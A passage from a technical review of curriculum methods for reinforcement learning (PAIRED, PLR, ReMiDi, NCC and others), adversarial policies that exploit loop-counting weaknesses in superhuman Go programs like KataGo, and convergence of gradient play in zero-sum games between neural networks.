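Nobody usually knows the best possible reward on a new level, so PAIRED trains a second student to estimate it. A round of training in the maze experiments goes like this:

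1. The designer, a neural network, places the student's start, the goal and up to 50 walls, one at a time, on a grid of 13 by 13 tiles.
2. Both students attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates the regret as the second student's best reward minus the first student's average reward.
4. The designer and the second student update their networks to raise this number, and the first student updates its network to lower it.

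The designer gains nothing from an impossible maze, because both students score 0 there. It has to find a maze that the second student can solve and the first can't.

The estimate can differ from the regret even with a perfect second student. If both students solve a maze half of the time and each makes four attempts, the second student's best result is a success 94% of the time. Counting a success as 1, the estimated regret averages 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44, although neither student is better than the other. Dennis and colleagues found that taking the best attempt reduced the noise in the designer's reward. They also found that training both students on the ordinary maze reward produced more complex behaviour, but they used regret to train the policies in their main tests.

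### The guarantee needs teamwork

The main theorem treats the designer and the second student as a single player. If that combined player's policy and the student's policy are best responses to each other, then the student has a minimax regret policy. *SPADE* (2026) contains a closely related theorem for a language model that designs environments.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which none of the three can gain by changing only its own policy, guarantees much less. Dennis and colleagues show that the student then does at least as well as the second student on every level. The student could always copy the second student, so the regret at an equilibrium can't be above 0. The designer could switch to any other level, so the regret can't be above 0 on those levels either. But the second student may also do badly on a level, so this doesn't guarantee that the student does well.

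Suppose some levels contain bridges and neither student can cross one. The designer poses a bridge with probability e, and the second student crosses it with probability f, while the first student always fails. Their shared reward from bridges is

$$J = e\,f.$$

If e and f are both 0, neither the designer nor the second student can gain by changing alone, because both students would fail equally on bridges and the second student never encounters one. This is an exact Nash equilibrium with a regret estimate of 0, even though the first student's true regret on bridges may be close to 1. The designer and the second student could earn 1 only if both changed.

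As with the side passage that Alice neglected, even a small change by both players together doesn't help if the usual choice still brings more reward. If familiar levels give the designer a reward of 0.2, bridges give it more only once the second student can cross them more than one time in five.

Dennis and colleagues worried that the second student could get stuck in this way, so they tried two alternatives. One replaced it with a population of students, and the other treated whichever of two students was currently better as the second student. Both did worse than the original, perhaps because the designer no longer had a fixed partner to coordinate with.

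### Mazes that PAIRED could solve

The original version of PAIRED did well compared with the alternatives of the time. Trained students made 50 attempts at each of the mazes, which a person had drawn. PAIRED's students solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a larger maze in 18%. Students whose designer was rewarded when they failed solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and students trained on random mazes never solved either.

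The outcome can depend heavily on how the designer starts out. Dennis and colleagues also tried a designer that went through all 169 tiles in order and chose to put the start, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. This designer could produce more kinds of maze, but its students learned to solve paths only about 2 steps long, compared with about 15 for the usual design. They attribute this to an untrained designer of this kind making mostly impossible mazes. Both students score 0 on these, so the designer has no regret signal to learn from.

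### Neural networks in place of a matrix

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) object in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PAIRED's proof describes a different game from the one used in training. The proof uses a payoff matrix with one row for each of the student's deterministic policies, whereas PAIRED trains neural networks whose policies are stochastic and change through small parameter updates.

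In a matrix game, a player can move probability directly from one complete policy to another, and its reward against a fixed opponent changes linearly as it does so. If the new policy is better, every small shift towards it raises the reward. A network has to pass through the policies in between, which may be worse than both. The learner that stopped at 8 in the four-action trap had this problem.

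The proof also uses the minimax theorem, which can fail too. Suppose the student sets a number x and the designer a number y, both between 0 and 1, and the regret is (x − y)². The student tries to minimize the regret and the designer tries to maximize it. No pair of numbers is an equilibrium, because the student can always reduce the regret to zero by matching y, and the designer can then raise it by changing y. There would be an equilibrium if the designer could choose 0 and 1 with equal probability, with the student at one half, but a theorem about such mixtures doesn't automatically apply to the parameters of two networks.

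Monette and colleagues conclude that PAIRED is unlikely to converge to a Nash equilibrium. Their argument removes the reason to expect convergence but doesn't prove that a given run fails to converge. It doesn't change the maze results, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

### Replaying random levels

Many later methods drop the designer network. In prioritised level replay (PLR), a program generates levels at random, scores them and stores the highest-scoring ones, often about 4,000. The student then trains mostly on stored levels with high scores, and a staleness term brings back levels it hasn't trained on recently. In the robust version, the student trains only on stored levels, and the program uses its results on new levels only to score them.

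True regret is rarely available, so PLR uses substitutes. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for two of them. "Positive value loss" measures how far results exceed the student's predictions, ignoring shortfalls and averaging over the steps of an episode. "Maximum Monte Carlo" is the highest reward the student has earned on the level minus the reward it predicts.

Both substitutes give a score of 0 to a level that the student has always failed and correctly predicts it will fail, which is also the score they give an impossible level. In the table of mazes above, the 25-step maze would score 0 although its regret is 0.91. PAIRED can do better, but only if the second student has found the way through the maze. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats a related criticism, that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are sparse, which makes them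 unreliable for identifying levels within the student's reach.

A different score is learnability, which Tzannetos and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Rutherford and colleagues used for choosing levels in 2024. If the student solves a level with probability p, its learnability is

$$p\,(1-p).$$

The quantity p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level, is 0.25 when the student solves the level half the time and about 0.01 when it solves it 99% of the time. For a softmax choice between one right and one wrong action, it is also the derivative of p with respect to the right action's score, so it favours levels where a small update can raise p the most. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it for the same kind of selection.

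But rewarding learnability removes the incentive that the equilibrium proofs rely on. A level that the student never solves scores 0, so a designer rewarded for learnability gains nothing by posing it, even if it is solvable. The student can reach such a level only if practice on other levels happens to raise p, its success rate on that level, above 0.

### How exact regret can stop learning

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that remains even if the designer knows the exact regret and training reaches an exact equilibrium. In its example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the student, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The student earns 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for choosing the wrong one. The designer can also give the student ordinary mazes, where it can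 see enough to find the goal and earns at most 0.9.

If the student goes left with probability p, its regret is 2(1 − p) in the left-hand maze and 2p in the right-hand one. The student minimizes the larger regret at p = ½, where both are 1. In an ordinary maze, even a student that always fails has a regret of at most 0.9. The designer therefore presents only the two T-mazes, each half the time, and the student goes left or right with equal probability.

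This is an exact Nash equilibrium, and the student has a minimax regret policy, even if it can't solve any ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call the problem regret stagnation. It resembles the slope that kept Alice from returning to the room, because one challenge again gives the task-setter a high reward however good the solver is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates expected regret into a part that better play could remove and an irreducible part, which makes up all of the regret in the T-mazes.

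Learnability doesn't detect the problem in this example. The student solves each T-maze half of the time, so both get the highest possible score.

To test the idea, Beukman and colleagues gave robust PLR the exact regret as its score. It trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. In another experiment, the student had to pull the one correct lever out of 64. The designer could hide the answer, which made the stakes ten times as high. Guessing with a hidden answer leaves an average regret of about 19.7, while the regret with a visible answer is never more than 2. PLR therefore trained almost exclusively on hidden answers. Its student found the correct lever about 1 time in 64 when the answer was hidden, which is the best possible rate, but it also failed when the answer was visible.

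Their remedy, ReMiDi, works in stages, the first of which looks for an ordinary minimax regret equilibrium. The program then fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels used so far, and a new designer chooses among the remaining levels. The student can change its policy only where it can tell it is not on an earlier level. In the example, it keeps tossing a coin in the T-mazes and then learns the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that each stage preserves the original worst-case regret and never raises the worst regret on the remaining levels.

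ReMiDi solved the visible-lever levels perfectly while guessing equally well on the others. It also did better on the ordinary mazes and on four simulated walking robots, where the designer could set a task with a hidden correct action. The "ant" robot, for instance, earned 257 points on the normal walking task under ReMiDi and −50 under PLR.

The theorem has the same gap as PAIRED's. It assumes that every stage reaches an equilibrium, but the program trains each stage for a fixed time. The program also uses one network for all stages, so it can only approximately preserve the earlier behaviour. The experimenters deliberately chose levels with a lot of irreducible regret. They write that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because imperfect estimates of regret keep the designer from detecting it.

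### NCC: a designer with a fixed list

Monette and colleagues tried to close the gap between equilibrium and training. Their method, NCC (for "nonconvex-concave"), keeps a neural network for the student but replaces the designer's network with a table that holds one probability for each level on a fixed list. The two players optimise

$$\min_x \max_y \;\sum_i y_i\, s_i(x) \;+\; \alpha H(y), \qquad H(y) = -\sum_i y_i \log y_i.$$

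Here x stands for the student's parameters, yᵢ is the probability of level i, and sᵢ(x) is the student's regret on that level. The last term is an entropy bonus for the designer, with weight α.

The bonus gives the designer exactly one best response to any student. If no other limit applies, the designer poses each level with probability proportional to e^(sᵢ/α). These probabilities change smoothly as the student changes, so the designer doesn't jump from one level to another.

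The two-target game shows why the bonus helps. Bob's single parameter p is his probability of going right, so his regret is 9(1 − p) for the right-hand target and 9p for the left-hand one. Without the bonus, the task-setter's best choice flips from right to left as p rises past ½, and the players cycle. With the bonus, at α = 9 and p = 0.6, the task-setter still poses the right-hand target 45% of the time. If it adapts much faster than Bob, Bob in effect descends a smooth curve whose lowest point is p = ½, and he settles there instead of cycling. He still wastes 4.5 steps on average because a single parameter can't do better.

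That difference in speed is part of the method. The proof requires the designer's learning rate to be about (ℓ/α)² times the student's, where ℓ measures how sharply the gradients can change.

The proof also requires a minimum probability, ξ, for every level on the list. With 4,000 levels and ξ = 1/40,000, a tenth of all training is spread evenly over the list whatever the designer prefers. The entropy bonus alone doesn't ensure that minimum. With α = 0.05, which Monette and colleagues used in some experiments, the designer would pose a level with a regret of 1 about 500 million times as often as one with a regret of 0.

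A minimum probability would also limit regret stagnation. In a list of two T-mazes and 3,998 ordinary mazes, again with α = 0.05, the ordinary mazes make up nearly all of the training while the student's regret on them is 0.9. Their share drops to about 8% when that regret falls to 0.5, and to below 0.2% at 0.3, although the student still has plenty to learn. With the minimum in place, their share would never fall below 10%.

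NCC also improves on Alice by measuring the student's score on every listed level before each update and using sᵢ itself in the designer's gradient for level i, rather than sᵢ multiplied by the probability of posing the level. A level with high regret therefore affects the designer's gradient just as strongly when the designer rarely poses it.

The theorem applies only to the mazes on the list, but a 13 by 13 grid with 50 walls allows more than 10⁴⁷ mazes.

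### What the convergence theorem delivers

Besides the conditions above, Monette and colleagues assume episodes of limited length, bounded rewards and a smooth network that gives every action some minimum probability. The score must be the regret or the negative of the student's reward, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. Under these conditions, with suitable learning rates and enough samples per update, they prove that the number of iterations needed is at most of the order of

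$$\frac{\Delta\,\ell^3}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\ell^3}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^4}.$$

By then, at least one of the student's policies during training has been nearly stationary, meaning that its gradient is smaller than ε when the designer responds as well as it can. Δ is how far the starting policy is from the best one, measured by the same objective. This result improves on a theorem that assumes the players are at equilibrium, because it covers the training process.

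However, a stationary policy need not be good. Suppose the list holds a single level, the four-action choice with two shared parameters from the first section. The designer has nothing to decide, and NCC becomes ordinary policy gradient. From the bad starting point, the student climbs to 8, where its gradient approaches zero, so the theorem's conclusion holds even though the student still has a regret of about 1. Coverage is perfect here, and the regret comes entirely from the student's representation.

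The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, or an equilibrium in which no large change would help. It also applies to the best policy visited, which may not be the last. Monette and colleagues leave convergence of the last policy to future work.

The bound is also very large. The constant ℓ is at least α/ξ, which is 2,000 with α = 0.05 and ξ = 1/40,000. For ε = 0.1, the second term alone then exceeds 10¹⁵ iterations, ignoring constant factors. The student's learning rate would be on the order of 10⁻¹³, compared with 0.001 in the Minigrid experiments. A smaller ξ, which covers a longer list, makes the bound even larger.

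### What the practical version leaves out

Monette and colleagues mainly tested a version of NCC that departs from the theory, because the changes improved the results. It uses a more complex training rule for the student (PPO) and an adaptive optimiser, and it often replaces low-scoring levels with new ones during training. It can also reward the designer for learnability. The game is then no longer zero-sum, so the convergence proof does not apply.

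They ran ten copies of each method on three benchmarks:

- On Minigrid, a set of mazes where the program can compute the exact regret, NCC solved more unfamiliar mazes than earlier methods. With regret as its score, it had a clear lead on the hardest solvable mazes.
- On XLand-Minigrid, a harder family of grid worlds, NCC had its largest advantage, but only with learnability as its score.
- On Craftax, an open-ended survival game, NCC with a generalised form of learnability beat the strongest earlier baseline. A simpler method that used the same new score did about equally well.

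The Minigrid result comes closest to testing the theory, since it uses a zero-sum score. On XLand-Minigrid, the published settings give the entropy bonus a weight of 0, which removes the property that the proof depends on. The Craftax result suggests that the new score mattered more than the way the designer learned. None of the published settings includes a minimum probability, so these experiments don't show how well one works.

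### Fourteen ways to train a walking robot

A much broader comparison appeared in October 2026. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 methods, using five runs for each combination. NCC was not among the methods. A level was a terrain with slopes, stairs, gaps, bumps and blocks, and a robot succeeded if it walked far enough without falling. These are some of the success rates, in percent, on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty:

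| Training levels | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | W01-TEK | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range of difficulty | 34.9 | 20.0 | 20.9 | 84.5 | 14.9 |
| Random, easy only | 61.6 | 33.2 | 59.5 | 90.2 | 14.1 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 86.9 | 14.3 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 11.3 | 23.0 | 81.7 | 17.6 |
| PAIRED's regret estimate, edited levels | 33.3 | 26.3 | 25.4 | 89.2 | 17.1 |
| ACCEL (positive value loss, edited levels) | 53.7 | 27.8 | 54.7 | 90.5 | 17.4 |

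PAIRED did worse than purely random terrain on three of the five robots, even though its second student doubled the amount of simulation. The methods in the two bottom rows start with easy levels, keep the ones with high scores and make small random edits to them. Replacing PAIRED's designer network with this procedure raised success on four robots, most of all on Go2. Replacing the regret estimate as well raised it much further on Go1 and Barkour. Both the learned designer and the second student's estimate therefore seem to have lowered PAIRED's success, although the easy starting levels may account for part of the gain from replacing the designer.

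Training on easy terrain did as well as the elaborate methods here but transferred less well. On structured terrain that no method had trained on, the Barkour robot succeeded 28.3% of the time after training on easy terrain and 38.3% after ACCEL. A hand-designed rule that moves a robot to harder terrain when it succeeds, and back to easier terrain when it makes little progress, was among the best methods more often than any other method.

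Earlier researchers tried to stabilise PAIRED by having one student imitate the other. In this benchmark, one-way imitation changed PAIRED's success on the random terrain by at most 1.3 points. When the students imitated each other, the method gave the best results on Spot but fell to 0.2% on Go2.

### Newer ways to choose levels

Yuan and colleagues' method, PACE, scores training levels without estimating regret. It makes a trial update on each new level, measures how far the student's parameters move and then discards the update. The level's score is the squared distance divided by the learning rate, which for a single small gradient step is roughly the improvement on that level. On unfamiliar Minigrid mazes, PACE scored 96.4%, averaged over the middle half of the results, compared with 80.8% for the strongest alternative tested.

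This score reflects what small updates can achieve and has the same weakness. A level the student never solves produces no gradient, so PACE scores it like one the student has mastered. A large parameter change doesn't guarantee lasting progress either. At p = ½, both T-mazes would get substantial scores, even though one pushes the student to the left and the other pushes it back. PACE's staleness term can bring back stored levels, but not levels that were never stored.

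*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) describes the forgetting that such a term guards against. A teacher that concentrates on tasks the student fails sets mastered tasks less and less often, so the student may forget them.

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) deals with forgetting by computing the payoff matrix explicitly. A language model writes both the levels and the policies as short Python programs. The system stores them all, tests every policy on every level, and finds the mixture of policies with the best worst-case success rate. The next level is the candidate on which this mixture does worst. Since the mixture also fails on impossible levels, the maze experiments need hand-written checks to reject them.

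For the stored programs, the matrix is the actual game, so the objection to PAIRED's proof doesn't apply, and the system can compute the equilibrium without small gradient steps. But it is an equilibrium only among the programs the language model has written so far, and the mixture can be weak even on stored levels. If one policy succeeds only when the target is on the left and another only when it is on the right, the best mixture picks each half of the time and succeeds in half of the episodes. A single program that checks the target's position before moving would succeed every time, but the language model has to write it first.

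## Superhuman Go programs with weaknesses that self-play did not find

When a program trains by playing copies of itself, the opponent's moves determine which positions it practises. Because a copy plays in the program's own style, the program practises only the positions that this style produces. In Go, this left programs that beat every human professional with a weakness that an amateur can exploit.

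### Improvement that goes in a circle

If version 1 of a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock, and each new version is an exact best response to the one before it, then version 2 always plays paper, version 3 always plays scissors, and version 4 always plays rock again. Version 4 is no better than version 1, even though each version wins every game against its predecessor. As in matching pennies, small steps don't prevent this cycling. When Zhong, Zhou and Peng trained rock-paper-scissors policies against the latest opponent, the policies circled the equilibrium (*Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, 2020).

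If a sequence of exact best responses settles, it settles at a Nash equilibrium, because the final version is a best response to itself. As Schmid explains, a player who follows an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game and plays both sides equally often can't lose on average against anyone. Unlike rock-paper-scissors, Go has a deterministic equilibrium policy, because both players see the whole board.

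Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, with fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If so, a program far stronger than any human should have few weaknesses that a weak player could exploit.

### An attacker trained against a frozen KataGo

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these to look ahead, and the network then learns to copy the search's choice of move and predict the winner. The updates are small gradient steps, but the search can direct them towards moves the network alone would seldom choose. The number of "visits" measures how much the program searches before each move.

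Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained an attacker to beat it, which is the best-response test from the first section. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not access its parameters. It started with random parameters, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict replies during search. A random player would lose every game to the full program, so the attacker first played early versions of KataGo without search. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version or one with more search.

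The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early. KataGo believed that it was ahead by about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The researchers then added a rule against early passing and trained a second attacker, with about 14% of KataGo's budget. These are the second attacker's results against the original KataGo, with the attacker using 600 visits per move:

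| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo is superhuman at 128 visits. More search helps, but it isn't a practical defence because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In five positions from games it lost, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

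The attacker played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so the rock-paper-scissors cycle appears even when one of the players is superhuman.

### The trap on the board

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

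Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo had 1,600 visits per move. The attacker played poor moves from the start, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began a small square group in one quarter of the board, which by normal standards was dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that gradually joined into a loop. From move 74 the attacker slowly enclosed the loop from outside. KataGo could have saved the loop with an easy move at any time until move 189, and would still have won by a huge margin. It played elsewhere and lost the loop and the game.

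In most of the games it lost, KataGo's estimated win probability was above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

Humans can learn to set the trap themselves. A member of the research team who is an expert Go player studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 out of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the server. The same player also won after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. The trap also works on other superhuman programs. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

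### Why self-play missed it

In the forum discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggests that the network counts liberties by a method that fails on loops of stones. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Such a network can easily count liberties by taking the total from one side of each stone, adding that stone's own liberties and passing the sum along. This works for a group that branches like a tree. In a loop, the total can return to where it started and be added again, so a loop with four liberties may appear to have eight or twelve.

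Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. The best evidence is that breaking the loop while leaving the rest of the situation unchanged removes the error. Wang and colleagues found that many versions of KataGo judged some pairs of positions very differently, even though the positions in each pair differed by a single stone and had the same best move.

To count correctly, the network must track which points it has already counted, and this is harder to learn. Self-play provided little training signal for it. Wu estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than one game in a thousand. At that rate, a network that understood loops perfectly would win at most one extra game in a thousand against a copy of itself that did not.

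The true gain was probably smaller still, because the opponent made the same mistake. If both copies evaluate a loop as safe, neither is likely to try enclosing it, and the game usually ends without revealing that the loop could have been captured. The trap also resembles the side passage that Alice neglected. A player has to give up much of the board, enclose the loop and capture it, and completing only some of these steps loses the game.

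Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest that playing a single opponent with identical reasoning may have left the network in a local equilibrium. One of their runs, which fits this well, trained an attacker starting from KataGo's parameters instead of random ones. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other attackers had made clear progress. A policy that beats KataGo 97% of the time exists, but small steps from KataGo's policy did not lead towards it. The researchers point out that the run might have succeeded eventually.

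### Repairs and new attacks

Wu's first repair was to start some self-play games from positions where the trap was already under way. KataGo's training already did the same for openings that normal self-play seldom reaches. From December 2022, the trap positions started about 0.08% of training games. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits. It used the same kind of trap, but at the side of the board instead of in a corner.

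Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was Wu's, after he had added more positions and given the program more time to learn from them. The second was a sequence of nine rounds in which a defender trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against the improved defender. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to keep its general skill. The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. New attackers beat all three:

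| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, to December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, to May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Loop around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
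| Nine rounds | Loop, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Loop in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack is the only one without a loop. KataGo gives up two stones, apparently to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The share in the last row is so large because the transformer had relatively little training. It played at about the level of top professionals and won two of three games against them.

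Defending against a known attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, the defenders used 282 days of processor time and the attackers used 5,114. When Wu added positions from the gift attack and the December loop attack to KataGo's training, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the loop attack's fell from 65% to 3%. But each defense failed against the next attack. To a human, the loop attacks are all the same trick, and an amateur can stop them by capturing the small group inside the loop first. In Scientific American, Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

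### Populations of opponents

Both research teams suggest training against a population of different opponents, which is the standard remedy for cycling. The three best-known versions are fictitious self-play, policy-space response oracles and the league that trained AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II.

In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of all past opponents instead of the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that has met rock once and paper three times responds to that mixture with scissors. With exact best responses in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the average policy converges to a Nash equilibrium, though the latest policy may keep changing forever, as it did in the matching-pennies run in the first section. Fictitious self-play applies the idea to longer games, with a reinforcement learner in place of the exact best response. Averaging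 the parameters of several neural networks doesn't give the average of their policies, so to store that average, the program has to keep the old networks or train another one to imitate the mixture.

Policy-space response oracles keep a list of policies, play them all against each other and compute an equilibrium among them, much as COvolve does with its programs. The method then adds to the list a best response to the equilibrium mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list starts with only rock, the method adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so it adds scissors next. The equilibrium among all three is to play each a third of the time, and the method stops because no policy beats this mixture on average. With exact best responses in a finite game, it always stops at a Nash equilibrium of the full game, although it may first have to list a very large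 number of policies.

The main agents in AlphaStar's league train against its current and past members, and more often against those that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, are trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and some are periodically reset to a starting policy learned from human games. If an exploiter were an exact best response to a main agent and still won no more than half its games, the main agent would have an equilibrium policy. The league is not guaranteed to reach such a policy.

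All of these guarantees weaken when small policy updates are used to find the best response, because the search may get stuck and miss a weakness that exists. If policy-space response oracles had relied on the attacker that started from KataGo's parameters, they could have stopped after 50 million steps and treated KataGo as unbeatable.

In the nine-round experiment, the attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly even though the defenders were still vulnerable. The round-9 attacker beat those same defenders, even with a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues think that the three weaker attackers had got stuck improving the first attack that partly worked. Against the final defender at 4,096 visits, two separately trained attackers also won only 4% and 5% of their games, while the round-9 attacker won 59%.

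The attackers in a population need to differ in more than their random seeds. Different starting points, as in AlphaStar's league, may help because attackers in Go often kept features of the policy they started from. Zhong and colleagues train several pairs of players together, and each player learns from its hardest opponent in the population. Their convergence theorem covers only convex-concave games, and they note that neural networks need not satisfy its assumptions. Their method also doesn't help with a weakness that no player in the population has learned to exploit.

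### Too few examples, or a concept the network can't learn?

The failure seems to have occurred because self-play seldom produced the relevant positions. Another possible explanation is that the network cannot represent loops, in which case more examples would not help.

The evidence clearly favours poor coverage as the explanation for the passing trick. Near the end of the game, the attacker's network typically mispredicted the final score by about 2 points, while KataGo's was off by more than 200. The attacker's network was of the same type and much smaller, but it had trained on such positions.

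The cause of the weakness to loops is less clear. Two months after Wu began adding loop positions to a few tenths of a percent of training games, KataGo's judgement of many of them had changed dramatically and was still improving. So the network can represent the right answer for many loops, and lack of practice was at least part of the problem. But practice on some loops did not carry over reliably to others. After nine rounds of practice against loop attacks, the defender still lost to a loop around a smaller group.

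One commenter in the forum discussion argues that both readings could be true, because a network that can't recognize loops in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, forget this while learning about another corner, and keep repeating this cycle. This did not happen in the nine rounds. Later defenders kept beating all the earlier attackers, probably because their training data still included the earlier games. The attackers won by finding new variations.

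Convolution can't be the whole explanation either, because the transformer was also vulnerable. It misjudged a loop even on an 11 by 11 board, where processing the whole board should be easier. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced the estimated chance of a successful attack from about 70% to 24% on 24 games from the original attacker. However, this was a test against a known attack, and the other defences also did well against known attacks.

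Most plausibly, self-play provided too few loops to rule out an easy but wrong way of counting liberties, and small updates then corrected this method case by case instead of replacing it. Like the Go programs, Bhandari and Russo's learner could represent the right rule but did not learn it. More coverage should still help, but a program can't practise all of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² positions. It needs enough variety to make the general rule easier to learn than a list of exceptions. To test this, researchers could train on many kinds of loop, hold some kinds back, and see whether performance on the held-out kinds improves as the training variety grows.

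KataGo moved to transformers in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Better play in general is weak evidence that a program is safe against loops. In Tseng and colleagues' training runs, both the transformer and a convolutional network became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they grew stronger.

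## Zero-sum games between neural networks: when small steps reach the global equilibrium

KataGo's weakness to loops survived because games against copies of itself almost never exposed it. But a game like Go should be easier to learn than the cooperative games in one respect. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's expected reward is the same at every Nash equilibrium, so the players can't settle at a worse one. They can still get stuck at a local equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium, or cycle through strategies without settling. Researchers have found conditions under which small steps avoid both problems, first for policies stored as tables and more recently for some neural networks.

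### A trap in the parameters

An invented game shows how a player's parameters can create a trap in an otherwise easy game. One player picks a number x to make the following loss small, and the other picks a number y to make it large:

$$L = (x-3)^2 + (x-3)\,y - y^2.$$

If the players can change x and y directly, small steps work well. The loss curves upwards in x and downwards in y, and the only equilibrium is x = 3 and y = 0, where the loss is 0.

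Now suppose the first player controls x only through a parameter t, with

$$x = t^3 - 3t.$$

Every value of x is still available. For example, t ≈ 2.10 gives x = 3. But as t increases, x rises to 2 at t = −1, falls to −2 at t = 1 and then rises again.

Suppose t = −1 and y = −0.5. Then x = 2, and the loss is 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. The second player's best response to x = 2 is y = −0.5. The first player would gain by raising x, but any small change in t lowers x. The pair is therefore a local equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the first player could cut the loss from 1.25 to −0.25 by jumping to t = 2.10. A gradual move there would have to pass through t = 1, where the loss is 27.25.

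The derivative of the loss with respect to t shows how many starting points lead to the trap:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{dx}{dt} = \bigl(2(x-3)+y\bigr)\,(3t^2-3).$$

The second factor is zero at t = 1, so sufficiently small steps never carry t past that point, whatever the other player does. Runs that start above 1 reach the equilibrium, and those that start below 1 end in the trap. If the starting value of t is drawn from a standard normal distribution, 84% of runs end in the trap.

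Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, prove that the same thing can happen in hidden bilinear games, where each player's parameters pass through a smooth function and the results enter a simple game such as matching pennies. For some functions, learning from a random starting point has a positive probability of leading to a stationary point that is not an equilibrium of the simple game. The construction relies on local optima in the functions, like the peak at t = −1.

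### Hidden convexity

The invented game has a property called hidden convexity. The loss is bowl-shaped (convex) in the first player's output and dome-shaped (concave) in the second player's, but it need not have either shape in their parameters. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) lists uses of this property in several fields, including optimal control and supply-chain management.

Hidden convexity makes a small gradient informative, provided that the parameters can still move the output. Call the first player's shortfall the current loss minus the lowest loss it could get against the current y. In the invented game, this equals

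$$\frac{(\partial L/\partial t)^2}{4\,(dx/dt)^2}.$$

Where dx/dt is at least 1, a gradient of 0.01 means the shortfall is at most 0.000025. At t = −1, dx/dt is zero, so the gradient is zero however large the shortfall is. The shortfall there is about 1.56.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition generalizes this idea by requiring that the shortfall never exceed a fixed multiple of the squared gradient. If it holds for both players, every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium.

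For a neural network, dx/dt is replaced by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter. Its smallest singular value measures how strongly the parameters can move the outputs in the direction where they have the least effect. If that value is zero, there is some change in behaviour that small parameter steps can't produce to first order.

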